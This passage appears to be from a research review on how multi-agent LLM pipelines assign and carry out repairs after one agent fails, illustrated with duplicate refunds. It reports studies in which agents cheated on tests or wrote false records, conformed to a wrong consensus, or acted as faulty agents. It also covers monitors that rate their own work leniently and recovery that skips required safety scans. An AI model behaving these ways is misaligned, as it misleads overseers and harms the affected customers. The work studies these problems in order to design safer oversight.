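| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |

The most informative comparison is between one safety lead and eight responsible coders. In both cases an agent had permission to fix any module, so permission alone can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is the volunteer's dilemma, since eight coders with the same duty can each leave it to the other seven, whereas a safety lead knows the job is its own. Timing may also matter, because a coder can finish its module before there is a complete program to test. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

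Escalation starts only when a coder has a concern, and in most runs no agent on the basic team had found a problem. The manager also can't edit files, so it would have had to pass any repair back to a coder.

The safety document didn't make agents test more or discover more harm, and the three behaviours explained only 6% of its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own modules. This would explain why the document and the safety lead worked well together, since the document affects how coders build each module and the safety lead makes sure that someone checks the whole system.

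To check that the extra safety instructions didn't explain the whole effect, Srinivasan and colleagues also gave a single agent two sentences about its responsibility for safety. On sepsis, only the combination of lead and document reliably brought teams' results between those of the ordinary single agent and this more cautious one. The combination also helped in the worst tenth of runs.

The evidence for a safety lead is weaker on the news task. Across all five models, the lead alone closed 1.5 points of the 12.4-point gap between teams and single agents, the document alone closed 5.3, and the two together closed 8.5. With both, teams came within a few points of single agents on every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. For the consulting proposals, the equivalent role was an ethics lead who had authority over the team and sat outside the normal chain of delegation.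 With Opus 4.1, adding this lead alone raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding the document raised it further.

As in Shen and colleagues' experiments, review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped on sepsis with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but not with the other models.

These results favour giving one agent in a refund pipeline the job of checking the whole batch and the permissions to correct it. But the experiments differ from the refund case in important ways. In the experiments, the two goals conflict, so a low safety score partly reflects a different compromise between lives and money, and a program can get a perfect sepsis score by treating everyone. Reversing a duplicate payment doesn't involve such a compromise. The program was also still under development,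 so an agent could repair it by editing a file, without recovering money or notifying anyone, and the coder responsible for the faulty module may not have finished its session.

The model that annotated the sepsis transcripts had each run's final result beforehand, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation. All the agents were Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently.

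### When the other agents agree on a wrong answer

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports that models' accuracy drops sharply when they believe other agents are involved. The experiment mainly measures conformity rather than the bystander effect.

Each model had to find an identifier by following three linked facts through a long system log. The prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. In some versions, the prompt said that one or more named AI models would audit the answer and correct any errors, though these auditors existed only in the prompt. When there were at least two auditors, the prompt added that all of them had already agreed on the wrong identifier.

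Shehata and Li ran 22,500 trials with three models, using background text from three benchmarks. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on one set of texts, from 100% to 43% on another and from 98% to 9% on the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell as low as 59%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. On the set where its accuracy fell to 23%, GPT-5.4 often cited the right evidence in its reasoning before giving the wrong answer.

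The version with a single auditor comes closest to testing diffusion of responsibility. The model had reason to think that someone else would catch its mistakes, but no reason to think that anyone preferred the wrong answer. Accuracy changed by at most 4 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 on the third set of texts, accuracy fell to 25%. Shehata and Li conclude that the main cause is the expected consensus rather than the mere presence of others. Accuracy also tended to recover somewhat with more than two auditors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra agent dilutes responsibility.

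No agent in this experiment had violated a duty, and the model was responsible for its own work, so it had no duty of repair to inherit from another agent. The result is still relevant to monitors. If two subagents report that all the refunds are correct, some models acting as the monitor may repeat that conclusion even after finding the duplicate in the records.

### Has anyone tested who makes the repair?

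*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest direct test. Its benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. In the "taking over" tasks, a model continues a session in which a weaker model cheated on tests or wrote a false record. To pass, the model must check the inherited work, repair it, tell the team, and make no false claims about it. Ordinary code checks the outcome.

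In the "taking initiative" tasks, something needs doing but is nobody's job, and no one asks the model to act. A colleague may be struggling, for example, or a task may have no owner. The benchmark also tests whether a model reports a teammate who falsifies or hides a result. The table gives the pass rates of the five models Wu and colleagues class as frontier.

| Model | Taking over | Taking initiative | Reporting misconduct |
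|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 72% | 100% |

The scores include only tasks that the model can solve alone when it has all the facts, so Opus 5.5 could do the underlying work in the takeovers it failed, which were more than a third of the total. All five models did better at reporting misconduct than at taking over, which suggests that an agent willing to report a failure won't necessarily repair it. The comparison is rough, however, because the two sets of tasks differ, and a model can fail a takeover by leaving out either the disclosure or the repair. The seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were weaker and passed only 16% of the initiative tasks on average.

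Wu and colleagues also found that agents that do well with one difficult teammate can do poorly in larger teams. In larger teams, agents approved more unsafe actions under collective pressure and didn't report misconduct because they hadn't fully inspected the work. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly tried to agree on one of two words. With one model and pair of words, the group reversed the individual agents' preference only when it had at least six members. The game didn't involve repair, but the result is another reason not to assume that large teams will behave like small ones.

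None of these experiments directly tests which agent repairs another's violation. The takeover tasks involve a violation, but only a single successor inherits it. The initiative tasks don't specify who should act, but the need for action doesn't have to come from a violation. Srinivasan and colleagues compared ways of assigning responsibility, but for a program the team was still building.

Researchers could test this directly with the refund case. They would end the failed subagent's session, leave the duplicate payments in the records, and give some of the remaining agents permission to reclaim them. They would then vary how many agents have that permission and whether the instructions make one, all or none of them responsible. For each customer, they would need to count how many times the agents took money back, since never reclaiming the duplicate payment and reclaiming it twice would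 both be failures.

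## Which agent should take over the repair?

In the sepsis experiments, one safety lead did better than eight coders who were all responsible. That is a good reason to give a repair to a single agent, but it doesn't settle which one. A developer could choose by at least seven rules. Two of them, choosing the agent that failed and choosing the most capable agent, resemble Miller's connections of causal responsibility and capacity.

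The agent that takes over the repair has to know about the failure and have the authority and ability to fix it. It should also be independent enough of the failed agent not to repeat the mistake, and someone has to take over if it fails too. The table applies these requirements to a pipeline like the one that sent the refunds.

| Who repairs | Knowledge | Authority | Ability | Independence | If it fails too |
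|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that failed | Often unaware of the failure | Can send money but not reclaim it | May repeat its mistake | None | No successor |
| The agent that delegated the task | Has the original request, but needs a report of the failure | Controls the whole batch | Often lacks tools for the work itself | Poor if its instructions caused the failure | Its own delegator, if it has one |
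| A backup named in advance | Needs the request and the records | The developer can grant it beforehand | The developer can test it beforehand | Good if its model and instructions differ | The next backup on the list |
| The monitor | Learns first | Usually read-only | Finding faults is a different skill from repairing them | Good, until it has to check its own repair | Possibly nobody notices |
| The most capable available agent | Needs the request and the records | Not guaranteed | The best available | Varies | The next most capable |
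| The winner of an auction | Learns from the announcement | Needs new permissions | Depends on accurate bids | Good if the failed agent can't bid | Another auction |
| A person | Needs an alert | Usually the widest | Slow, and needs tools or agents to act | Good | A colleague |

The named backup has the fewest weaknesses, but only because a developer can prepare it for the job.

### Giving the repair back to the agent that failed

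If the failed agent is still running, it has the whole task in its context, but language models are often bad at correcting their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 open-source models that don't reason at length before they answer. On average, the models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors appeared in someone else's text. Current reasoning models may do better.

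*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes moving the review to a new session, where the model receives the earlier work as external input. For the refunds, the company would start a fresh agent in the failed subagent's role and give it the payment log. This removes the old context but keeps the same model and instructions. If an ambiguous instruction caused the double payments, the fresh agent may misread it the same way.

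Taking work away from an unreliable agent has drawbacks too. *MeshHeal* (2026) points out that once a system routes work around an agent, it gets no new evidence of whether that agent has recovered. Rerouting also doesn't protect the task already under way. Even if the company gave every future batch to other subagents, it would still have 40 duplicate payments to reclaim.

### Giving it to the agent that delegated the work

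In several current systems, a central orchestrator handles replanning. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes one of them, Microsoft's multi-agent system Magentic-One, whose orchestrator also plans the work, delegates it and tracks progress. According to *Kaer* (2026), Magentic-One replans when progress stalls, while other orchestrators replan after a step fails a check.

Both triggers could have missed the double refunds, because the work never stalled and every subagent reported success. Replanning also aims to finish a task, not to undo harm. If the orchestrator assigned the 40 refunds again, each customer would get a third payment. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes internal states, which a system can reconstruct, from external effects, which need compensation.

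A new plan can also drop safeguards that the old one had. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanning service is down, the agent may complete the upload by finding another scanner or by skipping the scan. Similarly, an orchestrator that can't reach the company's reversal service might tell a subagent to charge the customers' cards instead. *Kaer* notes that existing replanning mechanisms don't enforce security constraints during recovery.

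*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes how recovery can also go wrong when the chosen action doesn't match the cause of the failure. For example, retrying a search that timed out is sensible, but retrying a payment whose result is unclear may create a duplicate. The proposed orchestrator therefore infers the type of failure before choosing a response, limits the resources it uses on recovery, and verifies the result.

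### From trigger to response

Tomašev and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for reassigning work after a failure. It is a framework for large markets in which agents with different owners hire one another, and they report no experiments that test it. The framework describes a cycle with four main steps.

1. **A trigger.** Something outside the task may change, for example because a service goes down or a security system detects a harmful action. The agent doing the work may also overspend, stop responding or fail a check.
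2. **A diagnosis.** The delegating agent looks for the cause and decides how urgent the problem is. An urgent case calls for a response prepared in advance, while a less urgent one leaves time to find another agent.
3. **A choice of scope.** The delegating agent can adjust the settings of the agent doing the work, give part of the work to another agent, or divide the whole task again.
4. **A test of reversibility.** If the failed part is reversible, the delegating agent may reassign it automatically. If it is irreversible and highly critical, the delegating agent must stop the work or escalate to a person.

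The last step is sensible, but one failure can have both kinds of effect, such as the double payments and their confirmation emails. A pipeline should therefore apply the test to each effect separately, and also to the repair. If an agent takes back the wrong payment, a later correction may not undo the customer's overdraft fee.

A delegation contract can also name a backup agent. If the first agent misses a deadline for proving its progress, the contract automatically gives the backup the task and the payment for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify a computation without seeing the private data behind it. But what the proof must show needs to be worded as carefully as a task description, since a proof that all 40 customers received a refund would succeed even if one was paid twice. The backup clause transfers only the original task, so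 a developer would have to add the duty to reclaim duplicate payments.

Where there is no central orchestrator, the agents can hold an auction. In the Contract Net Protocol, an older method, one agent announces a task, others bid according to their capabilities, and the first agent picks a winner. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent that defaults may have to pay the price difference. If it had agreed to do the work for $5 and the next agent charges $8, it would owe $3. This covers the extra cost of a replacement but not the 40 duplicate refunds. An agent whose session has ended may be unable to pay even the $3. A deposit would help, and Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put money into escrow before starting work, in case of a later dispute.

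When A delegates to B and B to C, liability passes back along the chain one link at a time. B has to verify C's work, and A has to verify both B's work and B's check on C. If C's failure costs A money, A claims it from B, and B seeks to recover it from C. This protects A, which may have no contract with C and no way to inspect its work. However, the chain determines only who pays, not who makes the repair, so A could have a valid claim against B while nobody reclaims the duplicates.

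In a very long chain, the person at the start can't reasonably check every agent further down. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", which are set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, without passing it on, or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. A developer could use the same points to assign repairs. The nearest agent above the failure to have accepted full liability would have to make the repair. That agent would need the right tools, and its owner would need enough money to pay for the work.

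Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a central delegating agent is a single point of failure and can track only a limited number of other agents. In an auction, barely qualified agents may pass a task back and forth, and one failure can set off a cascade of reassignments. They suggest waiting periods before agents can bid again, slower changes to reputation scores, and higher fees for frequent reassignment. A waiting period is awkward for the refunds, though, because the customers may spend the money in the meantime.

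Tomašev and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on people. Someone who gets constant approval requests may start approving them without looking, which they call alarm fatigue. A company may also put a person in the chain mainly to take the blame, without giving them real control. Tomašev and colleagues would interrupt people mostly when a task is critical or uncertain. For the refunds, one request that shows all 40 proposed reversals beside the amounts owed would probably get a more careful decision than 40 separate requests.

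### Finding the most capable agent

*Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a 1997 paper by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, presents STEAM, a set of teamwork rules that covers how to replace a failed team member. One application was a simulated company of military helicopters. When the failure of one role makes the team's task impossible, a team following STEAM takes four steps.

1. The team members look for agents with the capabilities that the role requires. They exclude any agent that caused the failure.
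2. They rule out candidates whose existing work is already critical to the team.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to the whole team.
4. It drops any less important commitments that conflict with the new role.

One simulated mission required some helicopters to scout the battle position while the others waited, but none had that job. The leader of a subteam that could scout volunteered the subteam and told the rest of the team. If no one can fill a role, STEAM declares a complete failure and the whole team returns to base.

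Excluding the agents that caused the failure gives some independence, and the announcement makes it less likely that two agents will do the same repair. The second step causes trouble for the refunds, however, because the company needs all five batches, so each of the other four subagents is critical until it has paid its own customers. The monitor is critical too if nothing else checks the payments. While they are all busy, STEAM may find no agent to make the repair. A developer could keep a spare agent available, but that amounts to naming a backup.

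STEAM also relies on developers to describe what each agent can do. A team of language models may not use this information even when it has it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even after the researchers told them which member that was. The agents compromised between their views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did so more. Compromising does make a team harder for a hostile member to mislead. Still, besides being identified as the expert, the most capable agent will need the authority to decide on the repair.

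Letting agents choose their own work creates other problems. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on 20 programming subtasks, which the researchers assigned in one experiment and the agents chose in another. The self-organising teams ran into problems familiar from computer networks, such as conflicting changes and the overhead of extra messages. A slow agent can hold up everyone else when assignments are fixed. Free choice lets another agent take over, but two may then change the same file at once. In the refund case, the equivalent is two agents reclaiming money from the same customer.

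### Teams with one faulty member

Experiments have tested how well different team structures recover from a faulty agent, though mostly on tasks where a repair means correcting an answer. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems without telling the other agents. They either rewrote that agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging texts.

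| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others, which also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, since the paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old, and each structure had only two systems, which differed in other ways.

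Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same work. An orchestrator doesn't always see several versions. In the refund pipeline, each subagent pays different customers, so the orchestrator has no second version to compare with the faulty one.

A faulty agent also does more damage if it assigns the work. In a simulated software company, the team scored 26.8 out of 100 on coding problems with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. This helps explain why hierarchies did best here but worst in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where the lead agent often lost the user's rule at the first handoff. An orchestrator is a reasonable choice to repair a subagent's mistake, but a poor one if the mistake began with its own instructions.

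False reports of a repair are also a danger. Huang and colleagues found that a comment that someone had corrected a bug could lead all six systems to accept code that was still wrong. An agent that inherits the log entry "duplicates reclaimed" should therefore check the payments themselves.

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. A "Challenger" instruction lets every agent question the work it receives, and an "Inspector" is an extra agent that checks and corrects every message. The table shows the results for a linear team of three coding agents. The team scored 76.2 when no agent was faulty.

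| Source of the errors | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the two remedies recovered up to 96.4% of the loss. Used alone, neither was consistently better than the other, so the agents already in the chain may be able to repair a fault about as well as a dedicated inspector if they are allowed to question it.

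In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, with 15 kinds of fault. One of the systems they tested, Table-Critic, has a judge that checks each answer and sends bad ones back for correction. After faults in planning, it still solved more than 89% of the tasks it had solved without them. For MetaGPT, a linear system, the figure fell as low as 44%. Table-Critic answered questions about tables while MetaGPT wrote code, so their structures may not explain the whole gap.

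The loop stops working if the judge trusts the wrong agent. Jia and colleagues told the judge to accept the other agent's output without checking it, then put errors into that output. Table-Critic kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model, which followed the bad instruction more closely. In other tests, some agents recognised that an instruction was unclear but had no way to ask anyone. An agent that takes over a repair needs a way to ask, because it may have to find out what the failed agent was supposed to do.

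Teams can also protect an answer by outvoting or ignoring faulty members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested networks of seven agents with one to six malicious members, and found language-model agents more reliable than traditional ones. But agreeing on the right answer doesn't ensure that any agent makes the repair. For example, all seven agents could agree that a customer received two refunds, yet none might reclaim the extra one.

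### What the repairing agent has to see

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the fault the same and varied what the agents could see. Their pipeline solved 120 arithmetic problems in four stages, and each stage normally received only the previous stage's output. They inserted a wrong number at the first stage and added an inspector to correct it.

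Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the original problem than when it couldn't. With two of the four models, an inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no results. With the other two, it lowered the accuracy of a pipeline that needed no repair by 19 and 13 points.

Passing on the full message history could not replace showing the original problem, because the history contained the wrong number but not the problem itself. Showing the problem to the first agent after the fault produced most of the benefit. With one model, this added about 60 tokens (pieces of text) to the roughly 918 that the pipeline used per problem.

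All four models that Bu and colleagues tested were small and had extended reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may differ in stronger models. The underlying point should still hold for refunds, because an agent can't tell a duplicate from a correct payment unless it knows what the company owed. It needs the original list of customers and amounts as well as the payment log. The best argument for choosing the orchestrator is that it already has this list, but a developer can easily give the same list to a backup or a monitor.

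### Should the monitor make the repair?

The monitor learns about the failure first. If it also makes the repair, the duty can't get lost in a handoff. The inspectors that Huang and Bu tested did both jobs, and they worked well when they had the right information.

The main objection to having the monitor make the repair is that nobody independent then checks it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models rate code changes and other actions from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk, sometimes unlabeled and sometimes labeled as the model's own earlier work. Its subtitle describes AI monitors that "go easy on themselves". A monitor that reclaims the wrong payment may therefore approve its own mistake.

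A monitor with too little information can also create new failures. Suppose a customer returned two items and was owed two refunds of the same amount. A monitor that sees only the payments would mistake one for a duplicate and take it back, much as the inspector without the original problem made correct answers wrong. A monitor that can move money is also another agent an attacker could exploit, so it needs its own monitor.

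These objections are weaker when ordinary code can check the result. A short program can confirm that each customer ended up with the amount owed, whichever agent made the repair. Code can't judge as easily whether a correction email is accurate and polite. So it would be reasonable to let a monitor reverse duplicates within a fixed limit, but not handle the whole remedy alone.

Table-Critic's division of labour is a better default. Its judge finds the error, another agent corrects it, and the judge can then check the new version. In the refund case, the monitor could pause the batch immediately, since a pause is easy to undo, and report the failure to the inheriting agent. The monitor would then check the payments again and alert a person if nothing had changed by a deadline.

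### The refunds under three rules

Suppose the company chooses one agent to make the whole repair. The subagents can send payments and emails, and the orchestrator can pause and assign work. The monitor can read payments, and for comparison, assume it can also reverse them.

| Task | The failed subagent's role, in a new session | The orchestrator | The monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | No authority over the other subagents | Done | Can only warn the orchestrator |
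| Undo it | Can't reclaim money | Can't reclaim money or authorise a subagent to do so | Reclaims the one duplicate it found, and the other 39 only if it checks every payment |
| Tell those affected | Can email the customers | Can have a subagent email them | Has no access to email |
| Record it | Logs its own 40 customers | Logs the whole batch | Logs the reversals, but no other agent checks them |

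If the failed subagent's role has the duty to repair the failure, the new agent in that role reads the log and emails 40 customers to say that the company will take back the second payment. No agent then takes it back, and another subagent may still be paying people twice.

The orchestrator gets further. It pauses the batch, compares the payments with the company's list, and finds all 40 duplicates. It then assigns the reversals to a subagent that has no permission to make them. The orchestrator can't grant a permission it doesn't have, so the customers keep the money.

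The monitor is the only one of the three agents that recovers anything. But it checks only a sample of payments, so its usual routine would leave most of the duplicates in place. If it checks every payment, 40 customers who were told by email that the money was theirs will see it leave their accounts.

A backup could do all four tasks if the developer gave it the customer list, the full payment log, access to email, and permission to pause the batch and reverse payments. That is a lot of power for an agent that is usually idle. The company could instead give the backup only the list, the log and permission to reverse payments. The orchestrator would then send the emails, and the monitor would pause the batch and do the final check. The backup would still have to check that the others had done their parts, because if each agent attended only to its own task, the customers could be left waiting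 for an explanation.

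## How can a pipeline be built so that the repair is carried out?

Splitting the repair between a backup, the orchestrator and the monitor works only if something ensures that each does its part. A language model is a poor choice for this because it can overlook a step and its session can end, so the systems described below handle much of it in ordinary code. Their methods come largely from older software, whose developers also had to decide what happens when one part crashes or leaves a task unfinished.

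### Restarting the agent that failed

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone systems in the 1980s, made supervision trees popular. Every working process has a parent process, called its supervisor, which restarts it if it crashes. If it crashes more than a set number of times within a set period, the supervisor shuts down its other processes and then itself, and its own supervisor handles the failure. The tree therefore determines in advance which supervisor responds to a failure and which one responds next if that doesn't work.

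An orchestrator could supervise its subagents in the same way, but this wouldn't help with the double refunds. The subagent ended normally and reported success, so a supervisor would not have restarted it. A restart also resets only the process's internal state and leaves the bank's records unchanged. Like replanning, it could lead to a third payment.

Durable Functions, a Microsoft service that resumes interrupted programs, has a similar limit. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), the proof that the service behaves like a fault-free one excludes calls to outside systems, because repeating a call can produce a visible duplicate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, lists duplicated actions after a restart as a known failure and notes that a restart can also revive a permission the agent had already used up.

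### Undoing the steps in reverse

In a database, long jobs hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of small transactions that can be interleaved with other work. The database guarantees that either all the transactions finish or compensating transactions amend the changes the unfinished job made.

Each transaction Tᵢ in the sequence T₁, T₂, … Tₙ has a compensation Cᵢ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. Tⱼ needs no compensation, because each transaction takes effect completely or not at all. If a traveller books a flight and then a hotel, but the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

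In the refund case, the subagent paid each customer and then sent an email. Working backwards, the pipeline would first correct the email and then reclaim the money. This order also suits the customers, who would hear about the mistake before the money left their accounts.

A saga would still handle the double refunds badly. It starts compensating when a step fails, and none of the subagent's steps failed. If something else triggered the compensation, the saga would reverse every payment, leaving 40 customers with no refund. The pipeline needs a trigger that compares the payments with what the company owed, and a compensation that takes back only the excess.

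*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of language-model agents. It stores each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning outside the agents' contexts, along with a graph of which steps depend on which. Another agent can then run the compensation when the original agent is no longer available, as happens after the subagent's session ends.

Chang and Geng's experiments, from March 2025, mostly tested planning, but one shows how a repair can go wrong. Claude 3.7 had to reschedule a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. The new schedule left the oven unattended and allowed only 30 minutes for an hour's drive, although the model had been given both constraints. An agent that plans a repair could similarly forget that each customer must keep one payment. Chang and Geng had separate agents with very short contexts remember the constraints.

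### Taking recovery away from the model

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the recovery to ordinary code. Its program records every tool call in a persistent log. When a call fails, the program retries it if the problem looks temporary, and otherwise prompts a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, the program undoes all the completed calls in reverse order and reports the rollback to the agent.

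To undo a call, the program needs the name of the tool that reverses it. A tool's developer can include this in the tool's definition, for instance by pairing "book flight" with "cancel flight", so that every agent using the tool has it. If nobody has declared a pair, a model guesses one.

In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. Ordinary agents never succeeded, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all the systems failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the systems. Perera and colleagues also had to modify SagaLLM's published code to make it run.

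Perera and colleagues also ran SagaLLM on a scheduling task that permanent machine failures had made unsolvable. When they removed the limits on tokens and planning iterations, SagaLLM replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. A repair in the refund pipeline therefore needs a cap on how many payments it can reverse.

Another system, STRATUS, has a single Undo Agent. According to *POLAR* (2026), this agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them if a transaction has to be abandoned. In effect, the developers have chosen in advance one agent that inherits the duty to repair anything the other agents do.

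### Actions with no undo

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no opposite. But sending an email does have side effects, and no tool can unsend it. After the double refunds, RAC could skip the 40 confirmation emails without anyone noticing that they needed a correction.

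A safer approach is to classify each action before any agent takes it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses three classes: compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable. Non-compensable actions need explicit authorisation. The double refunds would be partially compensable and the confirmation emails non-compensable.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays outward actions. The system changes local files in a separate copy and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. It releases them only after checking the whole task. In 45 workflows designed to break a policy, ordinary execution stopped none of the violations, existing kinds of defence stopped 14, and this system stopped all 45.

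An outbox could have prevented the double refunds, because a check of the whole batch would have found 80 payments waiting for 40 customers. But the check would need a rule about totals, and every customer would have to wait until the batch was complete. Once the payments leave the outbox, the system can't roll them back and can only keep the records needed for a later repair.

Few systems have any of this machinery. *Always-On Agents* found some way of rolling back in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed.

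### Declaring who reports and who repairs

A list of compensations doesn't specify which agent must start them. In an ordinary program, a function that can't handle a problem raises an exception, which passes to the code that called the function. The caller usually has more information about what the problem means. Agents that work as peers have no caller, so a developer has to decide which agent reports a problem and which one handles it.

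Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues build these two responsibilities into the organisation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes their approach as an accountability protocol that an agent follows when it joins. The agent agrees in advance to report certain problems and, if the organisation appoints it, to treat them. The researchers implemented this approach in JaCaMo, a platform for programming organisations of agents.

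For each foreseeable failure, the developer declares what triggers a report, which agent must make it, what facts it must contain, and which agent must respond. In one example, a patient consults a doctor and should receive medicine from a pharmacist within five days. If the medicine doesn't arrive, the patient must report it.

- If the doctor hasn't written a prescription, the report goes to the doctor and gives the symptoms and the date of the consultation.
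- If the doctor has written one, the report goes to the pharmacist and gives the date and the doctor's name. The pharmacist then sends the medicine again or fills the late prescription.
- If the prescription never reached the pharmacist, the pharmacist reports this to the doctor, who has to respond.

The platform turns each declaration into obligations. The patient must first report the problem, and once the report exists, the doctor or pharmacist must treat the problem. The platform rejects reports that come from the wrong agent or leave out a required fact. Every agent can look up whether the doctor has written a prescription, and the patient doesn't need to know anything else about what went wrong.

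If a customer had received two payments for one refund, the monitor would have to report the customer, both payment numbers and the amount owed, and the backup would have to respond.

Exceptions cover only the failures a developer foresaw. Baldoni and colleagues therefore also define accountability agreements, which let one agent ask another for an account of its work whenever it decides to. An orchestrator that noticed an odd total could use one even if nobody had declared a rule about totals. Language models pose a harder problem because they can accept an obligation and then not act on it, whereas JaCaMo's agents follow plans that programmers wrote for each goal. *Designing for Accountable Agents* argues for a more general model in which different kinds of agents, and possibly people, can hold one another accountable.

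### An algorithm for taking over a repair

These methods can be combined into a short procedure. An ordinary program, here called the takeover program, runs it and keeps a record of the case on disk.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | The monitor finds a difference between what the company owed and what it paid, and opens a case | Every agent reports success and nobody looks further |
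| 2. Stop | The program pauses work that could add to the harm | New duplicates appear during the repair |
| 3. Name | The program picks the first agent on a list that the developer wrote | Several agents make the repair, or none does |
| 4. Transfer | The program gives that agent the original rule, the amounts owed, the log and the permissions it needs | The agent can't recognise a duplicate, or can't reverse it |
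| 5. Acknowledge | The agent restates the duty before a deadline | The program sends the duty to a session that has ended and treats it as accepted |
| 6. Pass on | If the agent is silent or restates the duty wrongly, the program cancels its permissions and names the next one | The repair waits for an agent that will never act |
| 7. Verify | A different agent or program compares the payments with the amounts owed | A false report of success ends the repair |
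| 8. Close | The program closes the case when every customer has the right amount or a named person has accepted what remains | Unfinished parts get forgotten, and the agent keeps its permissions |

An agent can also acknowledge the duty and then do nothing, so the repair itself needs a second deadline, with the same consequence if the agent misses it. This procedure passes on the duty to repair, whereas the backup clause in a delegation contract passes on the original task.

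A program that gets no reply from an agent can't determine whether the agent has stopped or is just slow. If the deadline is short, the program will sometimes replace an agent that was about to act, and both agents may then attempt the same repair. If the deadline is long, more customers will have spent the money before the repair is made. The developer can choose a short deadline if the repair is safe to run twice, because replacing a slow agent then does little harm.

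The list of successors has to be finite and should end with a person, since agents could otherwise pass the duty around forever. If that person doesn't answer either, the batch stays paused and the program keeps sending alerts.

A supervision tree works well for handling crashes of the takeover program itself. A supervisor can restart the program, which reads the case record and continues after the last step recorded as complete. The program may repeat a step that it had finished but not yet recorded, which is another reason to make every step safe to repeat.

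### Making the repair safe to run twice

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Take back £25" isn't idempotent, because a second attempt takes another £25. Even if each agent checks the customer's payments first, two agents could both see two payments and each take one back.

The payment service itself has to avoid carrying out the same reversal twice. *Agent libOS* describes a method called RIFL, in which every request carries a fixed identifier and the service keeps a lasting record of completed requests. If a request arrives again, the service doesn't repeat it. The service has to save the record in the same step as the change, because a crash between the two would leave a reversal with no record.

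The identifier for a reversal should come from the refund that the company owed, as in "refund 1147, return of excess". Every agent that tries to repair refund 1147 then sends the same identifier, and the service accepts only one reversal. If the identifier came from the payment to be reversed, one agent could reverse a customer's first payment while another reversed the second, and the service would accept both requests because their identifiers differ. The correction emails need identifiers too, or a customer could receive two and think that the company is taking money back twice.

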